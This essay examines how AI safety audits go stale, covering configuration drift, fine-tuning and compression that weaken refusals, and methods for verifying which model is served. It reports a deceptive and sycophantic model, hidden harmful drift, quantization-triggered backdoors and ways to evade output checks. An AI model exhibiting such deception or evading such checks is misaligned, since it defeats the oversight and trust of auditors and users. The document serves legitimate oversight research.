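Portfolio blindness occurs when an auditor examines only the most visible or best-behaved of a developer's systems. Readers of a favorable report on a public chatbot learn nothing about an internal tool with much wider permissions.

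Configuration drift occurs when the settings around a model change, or never matched those of the tested version. The model's weights can stay the same. Brundage and colleagues mention swapping one safety filter for another, or routing some users differently at certain times of day.

In the third error, the auditor assumes that safe parts make a safe system. Suppose model M refuses 95% of harmful requests and a separate filter blocks 95%. If they fail independently, 25 in 10,000 harmful requests get past both. But if the same disguised wording fools both, up to 500 in 10,000 get through. The laboratory's separate reports on the model and the filter would look the same in either case. An agent can also split a harmful project into steps that each look innocent. The auditor can make the opposite error by assuming that a worrying model makes an unsafe system, when strong controls may keep it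 fairly safe.

The fourth, boundary mismatch, is the mistake of judging a company's security by its public service when the computers that store its model weights are exposed. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have already had research-related intellectual property stolen.

An auditor can catch configuration drift by returning more often, but must examine more of the company to catch the other three problems. Even a daily test of the same chatbot would never cover the internal tool.

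### Fine-tuning can weaken safety without anyone intending it

In 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on harmless data could erode its safety training. Later experiments produced larger effects and extended the result to other kinds of system. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes tests on three models that take speech as input. Fine-tuning them on harmless recordings selected for their closeness to harmful ones raised the jailbreak success rate from single digits to as high as 87%. This is close to a worst case, and a customer's ordinary recordings would probably do less damage.

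Filters can weaken in the same way, since many are also AI models. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning of such guard models raised the attack success rate from 9.2% to 17.1%.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites research finding that a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing can be enough to deliberately remove a model's safety training. A developer that offers fine-tuning through its own service can detect the attempt and withdraw access, but it can do neither once it has published the weights. No process exists for evaluating the modified copies before people use them.

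In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University found that a change for the worse can also stay hidden. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before answering. With reasoning on, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice even when 75% of its training advice was harmful, and visibly changed only at 90%. With reasoning off, the same fine-tuned versions gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose.

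A laboratory that tested this model in its default mode could have passed it, and a customer who then switched off reasoning to save money would have encountered the problem. OpenAI's mistake in January involved a similar setting, called Extended, but there is no evidence that the mistake made GPT-5.2 less safe. Kaplan, by contrast, had damaged his models on purpose.

### Compression can lower refusals while quality holds

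Engineers who compress a model often check first whether its answers are still good. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 compressed versions of six small models with less compressed originals to test whether good answers also mean that the model still refuses harmful requests. In nine of the compressed versions, the main quality score fell by at most two percentage points or improved, but refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The table gives four of the nine. GPTQ and AWQ are common methods of compressing a model to 4 bits.

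| Model | Method | Change in quality score (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

Milder compression did much less harm, and none of the 16 versions that used roughly 5, 6 or 8 bits lost refusals in this way. The largest models Kadadekar tested are also far smaller than frontier models, so his percentages shouldn't be applied to ChatGPT or Claude. Other audits have found effects in opposite directions, depending on the model and method, according to *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026). An auditor therefore has to test the compressed version rather than subtract a standard amount from the original model's results. The paper also cites attacks in which someone prepares a model to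 behave well at full precision but badly once a user compresses it.

### The same name, two months apart

Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. When a single version was given the same question again, its answer differed only about 3% to 7% of the time, so chance could explain only small differences between versions.

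*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports a more striking change in a ChatGPT-5 model available to software developers through OpenAI's programming interface. An AI played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 14 long conversations, and graders counted how often the model did something harmful, such as endorsing a delusion, or helpful, such as suggesting outside support. In August 2025, an earlier project had recorded about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. By early October, the model with the same name showed roughly the reverse ratio.

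OpenAI announced an update on 3 October to help GPT-5 Instant support people in distress, which may explain at least part of the reversal. If so, the change was an improvement that OpenAI disclosed. A certificate based on the August results would still have been wrong by October. The study also used only 14 scenarios and a simulated user, so it can't show how the model treated real people.

Kirgis and colleagues ran the same conversations through the ordinary ChatGPT website, which almost no automated test uses. GPT-4o behaved much better there and referred users to outside help 40 times as often as through the programming interface. ChatGPT-5 behaved slightly worse on the website. OpenAI describes the interface versions as matching the website's models, so the researchers assumed that the underlying models were the same and the surrounding software caused the differences. Testing only the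 programming interface would have understated how well GPT-4o behaves on the website and slightly overstated how well ChatGPT-5 does.

### Evidence that models stay stable

Some new versions behave much like earlier ones. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that refusals and harmful answers vary less within a family of models than across families, and concludes that one version can represent its family reasonably well. On a test about offensive speech, Llama models rarely produced unsafe text in any generation, and unnecessary refusals rose only from 6.6% in Llama 2 7B to 8.6% in Llama 3.1 8B.

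*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused slightly more often. A model that refuses less often is not necessarily less safe, because it may only have stopped refusing harmless questions.

Some of the disagreement comes from how safety is measured. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety questions with incoherent text, which automated judges score unreliably. Their conclusions about fine-tuning changed depending on the benchmark and the judge. Kadadekar guarded against part of this problem by having a second AI model regrade 11,470 responses, and all nine worrying results held up.

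The findings are consistent if a model family's general character stays the same while particular behaviours change a lot. An auditor might then reasonably rely on an earlier finding that a developer's models seldom write hate speech, but not on one about how they respond to a delusional user.

### GPT-4o's update of April 2025

The clearest case in a widely used product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

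OpenAI had checked the update before releasing it:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality generally looked good.
- OpenAI's safety checks, which mostly covered harm by malicious users, did not stop the release.
- A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.
- Some of the expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

No test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed it as a risk for some time. When the favourable numbers conflicted with the testers' unease, OpenAI relied on the numbers.

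The update combined several changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward holding sycophancy in check. This is the third error Brundage and colleagues describe, and it happened within a single round of training.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and decided by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. It had not proactively announced the update, because it expected the effects to be subtle.

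The GPT-4o episode supports both sides of the argument about outside assessment. OpenAI found and reversed the fault within days, much faster than an outside auditor could have written a report. Five weeks later, it withdrew a week-old update to its o4-mini model because its monitoring tools had detected more flagged content. But a yearly certificate for "GPT-4o" would have covered the April update by name even though the assessor had never seen it. To catch the fault, an assessor who had seen the update would have needed a test for sycophancy, or enough confidence in the uneasy testers to give their concerns more weight than the quantitative results.

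### OpenAI's releases in 2026 against an annual audit

In a hypothetical example, an auditor certifies the models in ChatGPT for one year on 1 January 2026. The table shows some of what OpenAI changed after that date. The dates up to July come from OpenAI's release notes, and the last comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 10 January | Shorter thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking |
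| 22 January | New system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant |
| 10 February | Update to GPT-5.2 Instant |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| 16 March | Update to GPT-5.3 Instant |
| 18 March | GPT-5.4 mini, partly as a fallback when users reach their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| 28 May | Update to GPT-5.5 Instant |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| September | GPT-6 Astra |
| 13 November | Payment tool for agents |
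| 18 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for software developers |

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking nine days after the date of the imagined certificate, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Between March and November, it released a new model about every 12 weeks on average. The certificate would still have been valid for another six weeks when GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

OpenAI's own notes do not give a complete history either. They include updates to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 but have no entry for the launch of either model. An outsider who relied on them would have to guess when some of the largest changes happened.

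Even specialist evaluators have trouble keeping up with new releases. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models in November. Anthropic had already launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and its *Release notes* show that Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 were out by 28 September.

The count somewhat exaggerates the problem, because several of OpenAI's updates mainly concerned tone and formatting. Much of what an auditor examines also changes more slowly than the models do. Rules about who can approve a release or access the weights may stay the same for a year, so an annual audit can be a sensible way to check a company's management even if it is a poor way to check a particular chatbot. For the same reason, Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-changing matters once or twice a year and monitoring settings continuously.

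### Risk inside the company before release

Customers need a certificate only once a model is on sale, but the company may have been using it internally for some time by then. Staff use unreleased models to write code, run experiments and test other models. Some of these models run as agents with permissions that no customer would get. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it, and that an auditor would not normally know about an unannounced training run or internal use.

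The attack on Hugging Face is an example. It began inside OpenAI and did not depend on any customer buying or using a product, so a test of the public product would have examined the wrong part of the company.

Internal systems may also change faster than public ones. A training run produces a series of checkpoints, and engineers can give an agent a new tool in an afternoon without writing a release note. If an assessor examines only the final checkpoint, a week before launch, the assessor's findings cannot cover what earlier checkpoints did with access to the company's computers.

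Internal use has some safety advantages. There are fewer users, the company knows who they are, and it can switch an agent off without upsetting customers. These advantages help only if somebody monitors the agents. METR's embedded work at Anthropic and its assessment of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run are useful partly because they cover this earlier period of internal use.

### How other certified products change

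Certified products and organisations change all the time, and certifiers have ways to handle this. Software companies issue security fixes every week, and airlines replace parts on aircraft that fly for decades. Brundage and colleagues note that organisations certified for information security must maintain their controls continuously. In aviation, an organisation must apply to amend its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

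AI differs from these cases in how long an assessment takes relative to the time before the next model, not simply in how fast the system changes. Many online services change their code more often than OpenAI changes its models. But Apollo Research's four-month project at OpenAI, for example, will last longer than the average of 12 weeks between leading models. Accident investigators and regulators also have decades of experience with aircraft, while a model may leave service before anyone has studied it closely.

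Changes to an AI model can be harder for users to see than changes to an aircraft or installed software. An aircraft has a maintenance record, and a company that installs software on its own computers can usually see the version number. ChatGPT's users have neither unless OpenAI provides it, and a provider can change a model without changing its name. This is partly the developers' choice, since they could number every combination of weights, prompt and filters to help outsiders check that they are using the assessed version. Ordinary online services are often just as opaque.

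The most important difference is that the effects of changing a model are harder to predict. An engineer who fits a heavier seat can calculate the extra load on the floor and has good reason to think the change won't affect the radio. A programmer can see which lines of code changed and usually work out which functions depend on them. Someone who compares two versions of a model sees billions of slightly different numbers. In one experiment that Kaplan cites, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it then claimed in unrelated conversations that AI should enslave humanity.

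Changes to conventional software and aircraft can also have effects their makers did not expect, but the causes can be easier to trace than in an AI system. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an update of an aircraft already in service, investigators could trace the new software's part in them to a faulty sensor reading. OpenAI had all the records of GPT-4o's training but could give only an early assessment of how several seemingly beneficial changes had combined to make the model sycophantic.

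Better tools may narrow this gap. Kaplan describes a monitor that reads a model's internal activity during fine-tuning. It distinguished harmful from harmless training almost perfectly, including on some kinds of data that its designers had not used to build it. Outside evaluators of closed models rarely have the access it requires, but a developer could run such a monitor on every update and share the readings with its auditor.

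## Checking that the system in use is the one that was assessed

In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's new model, Llama 4 Maverick, reached second place on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* points out that the version the public could download was not the one that had earned the ranking.

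LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the ranked version's answers as longer, more heavily formatted and full of emojis. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. Meta's launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, did attribute the score to "an experimental chat version", but a reader could easily miss those words.

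The downloadable version of Maverick came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Willison quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that his team found it relatively easy to tune a version for the top of the ranking, and that the released version had no such tuning.

LMArena measures popularity, not safety, but a safety assessor could have the same problem. A certificate for "Llama 4 Maverick" could have been accurate about the version the assessor tested, while people downloaded a different version with the same name. Detecting the difference requires a certificate that identifies the assessed version precisely and a way to check which version is running. The four main ways to check are hashing the weights, comparing outputs, using secure hardware and proving the computation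 mathematically.

### Hashing the weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single bit produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. An assessor can print a model's hash on the certificate without publishing the weights, and anyone who has the file can recompute the hash. If the two match, the file is the one the assessor tested.

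Checking a model file's hash takes very little computation, even for the largest models, but a customer of a hosted service doesn't have the file. A dishonest provider could publish the assessed model's hash and run a different model.

A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because the hash changes just as completely when a provider harmlessly compresses the weights as when someone retrains the model to help criminals. Even saving identical weights in a different file format changes the hash.

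A matching hash of the weights doesn't show that the system prompt, filters or tools are unchanged, because none of them is in the weights file. When OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's system prompt overnight to reduce its flattery, the hash would have stayed the same.

### Comparing outputs

An outsider who can't see the file can still compare how two systems behave. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for companies that host open models such as Meta's Llama. In the main version, the tester takes 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asks the model to continue each one about ten times. The tester does this with a trusted copy of the model and with the hosted service, then counts how many positions in each pair of answers contain the same token (a word or part of one). The distance between the two systems is:

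average match within the trusted answers + average match within the service's answers − 2 × average match between the two sets

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If an answer from the trusted copy and an answer from the service also match at 12 on average, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they match at only 9, it is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To find out whether 6 is more than chance would produce, the tester repeatedly measures the distance between two batches of answers from the trusted copy.

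Gao and colleagues first tried this on models they had compressed or watermarked themselves. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the median chance of detecting the change was 77.4%. The test was much less likely to detect a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights, the mildest change they tried. It detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time. It always detected a swap to a different model, except between some closely related Llama models, where it succeeded about three times in four.

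They then tested 31 commercial services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from Meta's published weights. The tests had a 1% false-alarm rate, so chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average. Each audit cost under $1. Perplexity's services failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its services passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

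A different distribution of answers is not necessarily worse. On a coding test, the distance between two services' answer distributions was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, were less optimistic because they assumed the provider might be trying to cheat. They trained classifiers to tell an original model's answers from those of its compressed 8-bit version, and the classifiers did no better than guessing. On smaller models, the test by Gao and colleagues detected compression less than 20% of the time. On larger ones, it stopped working if the provider used the compressed version for only a fifth of requests.

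An auditor can't rely on identical answers to confirm that a provider is running the assessed model. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several hosts of the same model with random sampling turned off, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copy. The probabilities a model gives to each possible next token are better evidence, but many providers don't reveal them. A provider could also cheat, as Volkswagen did in emissions tests, by recognising well-known test questions and using the real model only for those.

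The newest test is cheaper and covers current models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. The test has a model choose from a list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which items they choose most often, so 50 answers to each of five questions form a kind of fingerprint. For the four models examined most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time about whether a relay was using the advertised model or one of 15 substitutes. Each check cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

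The same test often raised an alarm when only the settings had changed. GPT-6 Sol failed every time after larger changes, such as giving it a persona, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek Flash passed every time after some of them. An assessor might welcome an alarm about a new system prompt but could not rely on getting one. Miao and colleagues say that the test alone cannot distinguish a different model from a new tool or an added search function.

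Some services seem to substitute a different model for the one they claim to provide. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. An audit of three of the services found evidence consistent with false claims about which model was running at some of the addresses tested.

### Signed evidence from secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The processor hashes the software it loads there and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. A customer can check the signature over the internet.

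Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this technology to link a safety test to the model that customers later use:

1. If the model is too large for the secure hardware, the developer compresses it there. The hardware signs a statement linking the original model's hash to the compressed model's hash.
2. The developer loads the encrypted model, and the auditor loads the encrypted test questions and the program that runs them. Neither can see the other's files. The hardware runs the test and publishes a signed record that contains the result and the hashes of the model, program and questions.
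3. When a customer uses the service, the hardware refuses to start if the model's hash doesn't match the record. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the audited model and its score.

The first step partly solves the problem of harmless compression, because outsiders can verify where the new hash came from. But they still don't know whether the compressed model is as safe as the original. In Kadadekar's experiments, some compressed models refused far fewer harmful requests than the originals, which is a good reason to audit the compressed version and sell that same version.

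Schnabl and colleagues tested their system on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, compressed to 4 bits. They reported that it cost 21.7 times as much as using a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. But the prices they gave, $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the secure hardware and $0.12 on a GPU, differ by a factor of about 48. The 21.7 figure seems to leave out the cost of the secure area itself. Most of the expense came from using ordinary processors, and they expect secure GPUs to reduce the factor to about five.

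Cai and colleagues measured a much smaller slowdown on an Nvidia H100, a GPU with these security features. Running Llama 3 8B with the features on reduced the number of tokens per second by about 3% when 64 requests arrived at once, and by about 15% for a single request. Neither paper tested a frontier-size model, which needs many GPUs working together.

Customers also have to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have found ways to attack such hardware. The signature covers only what runs inside the sealed area, so the developer can change a filter or an email tool that runs on another server without affecting the signature. Cai and colleagues add that providers would have to adopt the system, open their software to inspection and give customers a way to verify the models' hashes.

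### Mathematical proof of the computation

A cryptographic proof lets a customer check that a particular model produced a particular answer, without having to trust the hardware or see the weights. This works because checking a calculation can take much less effort than doing it.

For example, suppose part of a model multiplies a grid of weights, with rows (2, 1) and (3, 5), by the input (4, 6). The correct output is (14, 42). Beforehand, a customer secretly picks the random numbers 7 and 3 and combines the rows of the grid: 7 × (2, 1) + 3 × (3, 5) = (23, 22). To check the server's output, the customer calculates:

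7 × 14 + 3 × 42 = 224

23 × 4 + 22 × 6 = 224

If the server had returned (15, 42), the first line would give 231 and expose the error. A real grid has thousands of rows, but the customer can replace them all with one combined row. In a proof that anyone can check later, the random numbers come from hashing the server's commitments to its work, so the server can't tailor an error to them.

Until recently, this was far too slow for large models. Gao and colleagues dismissed it in 2024, citing a system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. In November 2026, Anthropic and several academic and industry collaborators released FlashProve, a research prototype they tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, an earlier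 system needs 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 to 21 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. The provider must first create a public commitment to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Generating the proofs takes about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary use of the model.

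FlashProve's proof applies to a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. A proof needs one exact answer, but ordinary AI chips round decimals, and their results can depend on the order in which they add numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's top-ranked token at every position. A provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser check. FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations contain.

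*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system that handles up to 16,384 tokens and also proves that the provider followed the rules for random sampling and didn't cut the answer short. Its largest models have about 32 billion parameters. Proving a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the text. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Sable is therefore suitable for open models.

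Other methods take less computation but require the customer's computer to take part. *Maverick* (2026), which is unrelated to Meta's model of the same name, requires no work from the server beyond running the model. For Llama 4, the customer stores 3.3 gigabytes of data instead of about 400 gigabytes of weights. But in the small example above, the check is convincing only to the person who knows the secret numbers, so a regulator could not rely on the result later.

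A valid proof shows that the committed weights produced the answer, but not that a filter checked the answer or that the model is safe. Anyone checking a FlashProve proof also needs the full input, which is a problem if the provider adds a secret system prompt. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to produce such proofs without revealing the system prompt, but the reported tests mostly involve small models or parts of larger ones.

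### A certificate that identifies the whole configuration

None of these methods covers everything that affects an AI product's behaviour, so a useful certificate would list the parts separately. Suppose an assessor tests an office assistant on 1 March, and the developer lets it send emails from 20 March. The record might look like this, with invented entries and shortened hashes:

| Field | Certificate, 1 March | System in use, 20 March | Match |
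|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | 7c1e…a904 | 7c1e…a904 | Yes |
| Hash of the system prompt | 03bf…51d2 | 03bf…51d2 | Yes |
| Filter version | 4.2 | 4.2 | Yes |
| Permitted tools | Web search, file reader | Web search, file reader, email | No |

The assistant could now send a confidential file to a stranger, which it could not do when the assessor tested it. Only the list of tools reveals the change. The system prompt's hash stays the same because the developer describes the tools to the model separately. A cryptographic proof would still be valid because the same weights produce the answers. A comparison of outputs might detect a difference but could not identify the cause. A certificate that named only the product would still appear to match.

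Each field in the record is only as reliable as the evidence for it. If the developer fills in the third column by hand, the record is just a declaration, so it would be better for the server to generate the list from its live settings and sign it. "Version 4.2" is weaker evidence than a hash, because the developer could edit the filter without changing the version number. The record would also need fields for anything else that can change, such as the router or the thinking time.

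Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit finding state the assumptions and conditions under which it remains valid. Other people could then check some of those conditions, though the scheme would still need rules on what to do when one does not hold.

### Which checks an outsider can run

| Check | What a match shows | Largest model tested | Cost | Whose help the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
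| Hash | The weights file is identical | No practical limit | Almost nothing | Nobody's if the weights are public, otherwise the provider's |
| Output comparison | The answers to the test questions look alike | Current frontier models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 | Under $1 per test | Nobody's, if a trusted reference exists |
| Secure hardware | The listed model and software are running | 8 billion parameters | From about 3% of speed to 48 times the usual price | The provider's |
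| Cryptographic proof | The committed weights produced the answer | 400 billion parameters | About 40 to 95 times the usual computing time | The provider's |

An outsider can therefore run only the output comparison on a closed model. The comparison needs a reference, and the developer's official service is a poor one for checking whether the developer has changed the model. The assessor could solve this by collecting a fingerprint during the assessment, using the same settings that customers will have.

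At the prices Miao and colleagues give for Claude Sonnet 5.5, the fingerprint would cost $0.96, and a year of daily checks would cost about $17.50. At a 5% false-alarm rate, those checks would produce about 18 false alarms. If the assessor repeated the test after each alarm and the results were independent, about one false alarm a year would remain.

This would be a cheap way to notice an undisclosed update by an honest or careless developer. It would not catch a developer determined to cheat, who could recognise the odd questions about letters and colours and send them to the assessed version. Evaluators working inside a developer could check more reliably, if their contracts allow it, by hashing the weights on the servers customers use and reading the live settings themselves.

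## When an attestation should expire, be reviewed or be withdrawn

Suppose an evaluator finds that an AI office assistant has gained an email tool since its assessment. The certificate could stay valid until its expiry date, lapse immediately, or carry a warning until someone tests the tool. Certification schemes decide this in advance using four kinds of rule, often combined: a fixed term, periodic surveillance audits, a review after any material change, and continuous monitoring with an automatic downgrade.

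### Fixed terms and surveillance audits

A fixed term is the simplest rule, because a reader only has to check a date. *Article 44* of the EU AI Act caps certificates at five years for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and at four years for stand-alone high-risk systems. A provider can get an extension after a re-assessment. Four years is a long time in this industry, since ChatGPT is only four years old.

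The four-year cap applies only to certificates from notified bodies, the outside assessors under EU law. Declarations by providers that assess their own systems have no such limit, and the European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment only if the system changes substantially.

An ISO management-system certificate lasts three years, with yearly surveillance audits and a full recertification audit by the certifier before it expires. A surveillance audit covers only part of the system, including complaints, earlier faults, recent changes and the company's use of the mark. Between audits, the company must report significant changes. If it doesn't correct a serious fault, the certifier can suspend the certificate, narrow its scope or withdraw it.

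The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act, published on EUR-Lex, bring AI in regulated products closer to this model. They leave certificate terms unchanged but add an assessment of the provider's quality management system and apply the Act's surveillance rules to that system. Surveillance helps only if the certifier carries it out, as TRUSTe's missed reviews showed.

### How long a finding stays true

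Suppose that changes serious enough to void a finding arrive at random, six times a year on average. The chance that none has arrived after t years is e^(−6t). Adding up that chance over a one-year certificate gives the average time for which it describes the current system:

∫₀¹ e^(−6t) dt = (1 − e^(−6)) / 6 ≈ 0.166 years

The certificate is therefore accurate for about one-sixth of its term, or 61 days. For the other ten months it remains valid but describes an earlier system. The chance that it is still accurate on its last day is about 1 in 400.

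If changes that void a certificate occur r times a year on average and the certificate lasts T years, it is accurate for an average of (1 − e^(−rT)) / rT of its term. With six such changes a year, a three-month certificate would be accurate for 52% of its term and a one-month certificate for 79%. To reach 90%, the evaluator would have to reassess the system about every 13 days.

The calculation assumes that changes arrive independently at a steady rate, that each one voids the whole finding, and that no later change restores it. In practice, releases often come in batches. If the same six changes arrived in two batches of three, the share of a one-year certificate's term during which it is accurate would rise to about 43%.

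The calculation also assumes that the certificate starts on the day testing ends. If writing the report takes two months, there is a 37% chance that the finding is still accurate when the certificate is issued, and the expected share of the certificate's term during which it is accurate falls to about 6%.

A claim lasts longer if it depends on fewer things that change. The rates below are invented:

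| Claim | What would void it | Voiding changes per year | Accurate share of a one-year term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant, with its current settings, is safe for office use | New weights, prompts, filters, tools or routing | 6 | 17% |
| Even without filters, the model can't carry out a certain kind of cyberattack | New training or more powerful tools | 2 | 43% |
| Only 20 named employees can copy the model's weights | A new data centre or a change in access rules | 0.5 | 79% |
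| A safety committee must approve every release | A reorganisation | 0.25 | 88% |

An attestation is also more likely to stay valid after an update if the system passed by a wide margin. If a scheme allows one failure per 1,000 uses, a small update could easily push a system with 0.9 failures per 1,000 over the limit, but probably not one with 0.1. An evaluator can also tie a finding to the hash of one set of weights. The finding then never becomes false, but customers can't use it once the developer stops serving those weights.

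Annual surveillance suits the slow-changing claims. Suppose the committee's approval rule lapses once every four years on average. A three-year certificate without visits would be accurate for about 70% of its term. If yearly visits caught and corrected every lapse, the share would rise to 88%. With the same yearly visits, the claim about the assistant would be accurate for only 17% of the term.

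### Review after a material change

Aviation regulators re-examine an aircraft's design mainly when it changes, rather than on set dates. In the United States, the FAA's approval of a design, called a type certificate, normally has no expiry date. A design change counts as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that matters to airworthiness. Any other change is major and needs its own approval, which usually focuses on the affected parts. If a change is so extensive that engineers must re-examine almost the whole design, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate. Each aircraft also undergoes regular inspections, and the FAA can order owners to correct a newly discovered danger.

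The system depends on the manufacturer describing its changes properly. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to a type certificate from 1967. During development, Boeing extended the flight-control software MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The safety analysis Boeing had given the FAA still contained the 0.6-degree limit, and key FAA staff did not know about the increase.

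Under the AI Act, a high-risk system similarly counts as new and needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, explains that this is a change the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, the provider does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

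CERRE illustrates the difficulty with a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to judge employees for promotion and to analyse candidates' videos, the change is probably substantial. It is less clear what should happen if:

- the retailer retrains the software on the past year's applications
- staff lower the cut-off for the shortlist in the ordinary settings menu
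- the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version.

Any of these could change who gets an interview, including the cut-off, which involves no new code or training data.

General-purpose chatbots fit the rule even less well. Usually nobody has initially assessed them for a defined purpose, so there is no baseline to compare later versions with. CERRE asks what should happen if an agent with access to a company's systems starts helping with recruitment when nobody had decided to use it for that.

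Under the amended Act, a provider that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new duties apply generally has to meet them only if it later changes the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A private company selling an older system therefore has a reason to leave its design alone, even if a new design would be safer.

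### Live certification

Brundage and colleagues propose combining these rules in what they call live certification. Each certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. It also defines in advance which changes are material. The developer tells the auditor about planned changes, and someone keeps the list of conditions up to date. If a condition fails, the certificate carries a warning or drops to a lower status until the auditor has reviewed the change.

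The auditor reviews different parts of the company at different intervals:

| Subject | When to review it |
|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, general security and readiness for incidents | In depth, once or twice a year |
| Training runs, releases, further training and serious incidents | When each one happens |
| System settings, behaviour of the programming interface and patterns of use | Continuously, with software that records changes and raises alerts |

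Speed of change is not the only consideration. A setting that rarely changes may still need constant monitoring if a mistake could be catastrophic.

The four rules would give very different results for the office assistant, which received its certificate on 1 March and the email tool on 20 March:

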